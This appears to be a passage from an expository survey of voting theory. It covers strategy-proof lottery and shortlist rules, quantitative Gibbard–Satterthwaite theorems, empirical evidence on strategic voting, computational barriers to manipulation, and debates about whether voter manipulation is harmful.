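The Pareto rule, which returns every efficient outcome, remains Kelly-strategy-proof when voters can be indifferent between outcomes. But it can be manipulated if a fair draw breaks ties. Suppose Ada likes a best and is indifferent between b and c, while Ben likes b and c equally and a least. The rule returns all three outcomes. If Ada claims to prefer b to c, c becomes inefficient and drops out, so the chance of a rises from one third to one half. Brandt, Saile and Stricker prove that, with at least three voters and three outcomes, no efficient rule that treats voters equally is strategy-proof, either in Fishburn's sense or when a fair draw breaks ties. They used a computer to find the proof, which involves 21 profiles, and to show that any proof of the same kind needs at least 19.

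When voters can be indifferent between alternatives, Gibbard's decomposition no longer covers every strategy-proof lottery scheme. For example, it does not cover the scheme that always picks one of Ada's favourites and lets Ben choose among them when she has several. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to preferences with ties is both strategy-proof and efficient, where efficiency applies to whole lotteries.

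### Drawing a shortlist by lot

A committee may use chance to choose a shortlist and leave the final decision to somebody else. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility*, study rules that return a lottery over sets for this purpose. Each voter has a utility u(x) for every outcome x and a belief λ(x) about its chance of being the final choice. The value of a shortlist X to the voter is the expected utility of the final choice, given that it comes from X:

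value of X = Σ u(x)λ(x) / Σ λ(x),

where both sums run over the members of X. Voters rank the possible shortlists by this value and submit that ranking. The rule must be strategy-proof, and if everyone has the same favourite, it must return that outcome alone for certain.

| Voters' beliefs | Voters | Outcomes | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 2 or more | 3 or more | random dictatorship |
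| Equal chances | 2 or 3 | 3 or more | random bi-dictatorship |
| Equal chances | 4 or more | 3 | a wider class |
| Equal chances | 4 or more | 4 or more | random bi-dictatorship |

A random bi-dictatorship draws two voters, who may be the same person, with fixed probabilities, and shortlists the favourite each one names. If Ada believes that everyone on a shortlist has an equal chance of winning, she does best to name her true favourite, whatever the other voter names. With other beliefs, she may do better to name someone else. Suppose she values a at 1, c at 0.9 and b at 0, and believes their chances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, rescaled to sum to 1 on each shortlist. If Ben names b, the shortlist {a, b} is worth about 0.14 to her and {b, c} is worth 0.3, so she would rather name c.

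With three outcomes and at least four voters, some strategy-proof rules are not mixtures of rules without chance. In one example with four voters, an outcome is alone on the shortlist with probability 0.09, 0.27, 0.59 or 1 if it is the favourite of one, two, three or four voters respectively. If two voters favour a, one favours b and one favours c, the shortlist is {b, c} with probability 0.09 and {a, b} with probability 0.23. No random bi-dictatorship gives both probabilities. The rule treats voters equally, so a random bi-dictatorship that gave {b, c} probability 0.09 would draw each pair of different voters with probability 0.09. Two such pairs lead to {a, b}, so {a, b} would have probability 0.18.

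### Too indecisive, or too much left to chance?

Gibbard considered the strategy-proof schemes "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions. If 999 of 1,000 voters rank an outcome last and one ranks it first, drawing a random ballot still gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance. Duple schemes ignore what voters think of all but two outcomes.

Rules that return sets face a different objection, since somebody must eventually choose from the set. Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to study manipulation without specifying how the group will break ties. If the group breaks them by a draw with known odds, the whole procedure is a decision scheme and the 1977 theorem applies. Kelly-strategy-proofness can also result from indecision alone. With four outcomes, any rule that always returns at least three is Kelly-strategy-proof for strict rankings, because two such sets share at least two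 outcomes and so no voter can compare the sets. *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer, 2021) shows that when voters may be indifferent, some indecision is unavoidable for efficient rules that use only the number of voters who prefer each outcome to each other one. With three or more outcomes, such a rule can be Kelly-strategy-proof only if it always includes one of each voter's favourites.

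The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set are arguably not especially indecisive for strict rankings, since they return a single winner whenever there is a Condorcet winner. Gibbard's standard is also arguably too strict, because it counts a lie as successful if it would benefit a voter under at least one set of utilities consistent with their true ranking. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, count only lies that would benefit the voter under every such set. For strict rankings, some schemes that prevent these lies always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, and others never choose an inefficient outcome. No such scheme does both if it picks among the winners by a fair draw or depends only on majority margins.

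These replies depend on voters being cautious or uncertain. If a committee always breaks ties by a fair draw, its members know the odds and can calculate whether lying will benefit them, as Ada could when t was below one half. A committee willing to use a random ballot does not need its members to be uncertain. A random ballot may be reasonable for three neighbours choosing a paving material they can all accept, but much less so for a city electing a mayor.

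## How often rules can be manipulated, and how much it matters

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that there is at least one profile where a voter can gain by lying. If there were just one such profile in a billion, a city could ignore it, so we need to know how common these profiles are and whether voters take advantage of them.

### Distance from a strategy-proof rule

Some rules can be manipulated, but only at very few profiles. For example, if we change a dictatorship's result at one profile, almost every voter at almost every profile still does best by being honest. A theorem showing that manipulation is frequent has to exclude rules this close to a dictatorship, so we need a measure of how close two rules are.

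The distance between two rules is the fraction of profiles at which their results differ. A rule is ε-far from a set of rules if its distance from every rule in the set is at least ε. For example, plurality with three voters, outcomes a, b and c, and an alphabetical tie-break differs from each voter's dictatorship at 80 of the 216 profiles. It differs from the nearest rule with only two possible winners at 56 profiles, because b and c each win at 56. Plurality is therefore about 0.26-far from both kinds of rule.

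Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, consider n voters whose true rankings are random, with all six rankings equally likely. One voter, chosen at random, then submits a random ballot. If the rule is ε-far from every dictatorship and from every rule with only two possible winners, this ballot gets the voter a better result with probability at least Cε⁶/n, where C is a positive constant.

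The proof adapts Gibbard's argument, which uses Arrow's theorem, to deal with frequencies. Suppose a voter moves c down, keeping a and b in the same order, and the winner changes from a to something else. As with a failure of simple monotonicity, a voter who truly holds one of the two rankings then gains by submitting the other. So if profitable lies are rare, the position of c seldom affects whether a or b wins. We can then build a ranking rule that satisfies independence and seldom produces a cycle. A quantitative version of Arrow's theorem shows that such a rule must be close to a dictatorship or another degenerate rule, and the original rule must be too.

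Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a similar theorem for four or more outcomes, but only for rules that treat all outcomes alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that restriction, which had excluded any rule with an alphabetical tie-break. They measure the distance to the nearest strategy-proof rule. In both papers, the random lie reorders four neighbouring outcomes on one ballot.

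| Theorem | Rules covered | Minimum chance that a random lie succeeds | With ten voters and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | three outcomes | about 10⁻⁸ε⁶/n⁷ | 10⁻²¹ |
| Isaksson and colleagues | m ≥ 4 outcomes, all treated alike | ε²/(10⁹n⁴m³⁴) | 3 × 10⁻³⁶ for m = 4 |
| Mossel and Rácz | m outcomes, no symmetry needed | ε¹⁵/(10⁴¹n⁶⁸m¹⁶⁷) | 3 × 10⁻²²⁵ for m = 4 |

The first row gives an alternative bound that is more useful for small groups, because C is extremely small.

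These guarantees are almost useless for small elections. For plurality with three voters, the first formula gives a lower bound of about 10⁻¹⁵, but a random lie succeeds two times in 81, or about 2.5%. Even the original theorem can give a stronger guarantee. With ten voters and three outcomes, there are about 60 million profiles. At least one is manipulable, so a random ballot from a random voter succeeds with a probability of at least about 1 in 3.6 billion. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and they did not try to optimise them.

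The number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of voters, n, so the original theorem leaves open whether the manipulable share shrinks exponentially. The new theorems show that, for a fixed ε, it shrinks no faster than some inverse power of n. Some decline is unavoidable. Under plurality, a single voter can change the result only if the leaders are tied or almost tied, and the fraction of profiles where this happens is at most of order 1/√n.

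### What uniformly random rankings assume

No theorem of this kind can hold for every distribution of preferences because, as Friedgut and colleagues point out, for any rule we could choose a distribution under which only its non-manipulable profiles occur.

Uniformly random rankings also make every outcome equally popular on average, so close results are much more common than in most real elections. If 10,000 voters each choose between two candidates by tossing a fair coin, the chance of a tie is 0.8%. If each voter instead has a 55% chance of choosing the first candidate, it falls to about one in 10²⁴. A lower bound that holds for uniform rankings is therefore weak evidence about an electorate with a clear favourite.

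Groups can manipulate results more often than individuals can. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) shows that under uniform rankings with n voters, the chance that some group of B voters can manipulate the result is of order B/√n for many common rules, until it levels off. With a million voters, √n is 1,000, so ten organised voters would have a chance of roughly 1%, while several thousand would often succeed. This result too depends on the candidates being about equally popular.

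### How often a lie would pay

Survey data give a more realistic picture. In *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, Eggers and Nowacki used the preferences of about 220,000 voters from 160 election surveys. For each voter, they calculated how much more expected utility the best possible vote would bring than an honest one, under plurality and under instant runoff. They varied how precisely voters could predict the result and how many other voters voted strategically.

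When voters had fairly precise beliefs and few others were strategic, the average gain from strategic voting was about five times higher under plurality than under instant runoff. The difference was even larger with vaguer beliefs and more strategic voters. This is mainly because instant runoff transfers a vote for a hopeless candidate to the voter's next choice, while plurality wastes it.

A higher proportion of voters could gain by voting strategically under instant runoff when their beliefs were precise and everyone else voted honestly. For example, a voter may gain by ranking their second choice first if that candidate is competing with their favourite for a place in the final round, and only the second choice could beat the candidate they like least. These opportunities tended to disappear when voters were less certain or others also voted strategically.

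Simulations in *The probability of casting a pivotal vote in an instant runoff voting election* suggest that instant runoff and plurality give voters similar chances of casting a decisive vote. This need not contradict Eggers and Nowacki, because a voter who could be decisive gains by lying only if an honest ballot would waste that chance. That seems to happen more often, or to hurt the voter more, under plurality.

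Different rules look vulnerable under a worst-case measure. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) compares a lie with extra honest votes. Under any onto rule that treats voters equally, with m outcomes, some voter at some profile would rather lie than receive k extra honest votes, where k is at least m − 3. With ten outcomes, k is at least seven. Borda's method achieves this bound exactly, so no such rule does better by this measure. Yet the incentive ratio of Borda's method as a ranking rule is unlimited, so a designer should first decide whether to worry about the most a lie could achieve or about what it would gain a typical voter.

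### How often voters tell one

Voters may not notice when lying would help them, or they may notice and vote honestly anyway. They may also vote strategically without lying, because the honest vote is often the best one.

Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, distinguish strategic voting from misreporting, or voting for someone other than one's favourite, in Japanese general elections. They estimate that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of those misreported. At most about 4% of all voters were therefore strategic and misreported. Most voters had no reason to abandon their favourite, so the low figure does not show that they are unusually honest.

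Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, studied the British general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015. They used survey ratings of the parties and a model of possible results to estimate whether each respondent would do better by voting for a party other than their favourite. Only about half of those with the most to gain cast the right strategic vote, but that is still enough strategic votes to decide a close contest.

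### Does computational difficulty protect a rule?

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested that a rule might be safe from manipulation in practice if finding a useful lie took too long. They gave a rule whose winner is easy to compute, but for which finding a successful false ballot is NP-complete, even for a voter who knows all the other ballots. Unless P = NP, no method can solve every case of this problem in a time that grows only as a power of the number of voters and outcomes.

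They also found that many standard rules offer no such protection. To make a win under Borda's method, for example, a voter can fill in a ballot as follows:

1. Rank a first.
2. In the next place, put any remaining outcome that would not then beat a.
3. Repeat until the ballot is full. If no outcome fits at some point, no ballot can make a win.

This works for any rule that elects the outcome with the highest score, provided that the scores are easy to compute and an outcome's score never falls unless another outcome overtakes it on a ballot. The voter can then check each place on the ballot without deciding what goes below it. This condition resembles strong monotonicity but applies to scores instead of winners, so plurality, Borda's method and Copeland's rule can all satisfy it. Instant runoff does not work this way. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, report Bartholdi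 and Orlin's proof that manipulating it is NP-hard.

NP-hardness gives weak protection against manipulation because it concerns only the worst cases as the number of candidates grows. With three candidates, a voter has six possible ballots and can try them all. For instant runoff, Conitzer and Walsh describe a method of finding a useful false ballot whose running time grows roughly as 1.62 to the power of the number of candidates. With ten candidates this factor is about 125, which is trivial for a computer. In experiments, the method often found such ballots quickly even with hundreds of candidates.

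Groups of voters face harder calculations than single voters do, but they can often avoid them. Under Borda's method, a single voter can easily find the best lie, but finding the best joint lie for two voters is NP-hard. A group can instead have each member rank the desired winner first and the strongest rivals last. This simple procedure elects that candidate with at most one more member than the best plan requires.

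When votes have different weights, as shareholders' votes do, it can be hard for a group to work out how to manipulate the result, even with only three outcomes. Suppose the outcome with the fewest last places wins, outcomes b and c are tied for the lead, and the group wants outcome a to win. The group may have to split its last places almost exactly evenly between b and c. Finding such a split with unequal weights is NP-hard, although it is easy when the weights are small.

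The quantitative theorems weaken the protection further, because if random lies succeed often enough, a computer can find one that works by trying many. Real preferences, however, are not uniformly random, and, as Friedgut and colleagues note, only a few voters may be able to find a profitable lie.

A manipulation that a computer can find easily may still be hard for a person to find. Dellis and Kröger (2024) tested this in a laboratory experiment on instant runoff. Complexity reduced strategic voting, but voters tended to adopt a rule of thumb instead of voting honestly. A complicated rule may therefore produce ballots that are neither honest nor well calculated, which would defeat much of the purpose of protecting the rule from dishonest voting.

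### Is manipulation harmful?

Dowding and van Hees (2006), in *In Praise of Manipulation*, argue that supporters of democracy should not worry about manipulation, which most work on strategy-proofness assumes is bad. They first address the charge that manipulation is dishonest. In the 2000 US presidential election, some people who liked Ralph Nader best voted for Al Gore to stop George W. Bush. They wanted Gore to win, given that Nader could not. Dowding and van Hees call this sincere manipulation and compare it to buying beer because one can't afford champagne.

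A rule never requires insincere manipulation if and only if it is top-monotone. A rule is top-monotone if the winner still wins when some voters move it to the top of their ballots, however they reorder the rest. This condition is weaker than strong monotonicity, and plurality satisfies it.

Under Borda's method, a voter can gain by misreporting preferences without supporting a more realistic candidate. In the earlier example with three abc ballots and two bca ballots, b wins by seven points to six. If one of the abc voters pretends to prefer c to b and submits acb instead, a and b tie on six points and a wins alphabetically. The same kind of manipulation is possible under instant runoff. In the earlier 17-voter example, two voters whose favourite was a could make it win only by ranking b first.

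This distinction is useful to a designer who cares about what a ballot expresses, but a sincere manipulation can still mislead others. Conitzer and Walsh describe a candidate whom most voters like but everyone expects to lose. People vote for one of the two leaders to avoid wasting their votes, and the result seems to confirm that the candidate had little support. The result is also a poor guide for parties deciding whom to nominate next time.

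The other common objections are that manipulation gives well-informed voters an advantage over the rest and makes everyone waste time studying other voters. Dowding and van Hees reply that the real problem is unequal information, and that a chance to vote strategically gives people a reason to learn how the rule works and what others want. They see this learning as part of democratic life, not as waste. They add that strategy-proof rules do not prevent deception. In a two-candidate race, one side can pretend that the other is certain to win so that the other side's supporters stay at home.

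The British evidence only partly supports this reply. Eggers and Vivyan found little difference in strategic voting between education levels, so the skill does not seem to belong mainly to the highly educated. But older voters were more strategic than younger ones, and richer voters more than poorer ones. These gaps are smaller than the age and income gaps in turnout, but they add to them. Differences in how accurately people predicted the result did not easily explain the gaps in strategic voting, so better information might not remove them.

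Learning also does not always help a popular candidate whom everyone expects to lose. Voters who learn of the candidate's popularity still have no reason to switch unless enough others will switch too. Dowding and van Hees accept that manipulation can do serious harm in particular cases, and they regard unpredictable results as perhaps the strongest objection to it.

Their defence is most convincing for a small group that discusses its options before voting, since its members can learn what the others want and agree on a compromise. In a large election, voters depend on polls and guesses about what strangers will do. A city that keeps a manipulable rule can reduce the harm by making good polls widely available, but it should not treat a losing candidate's vote count as a measure of their support.
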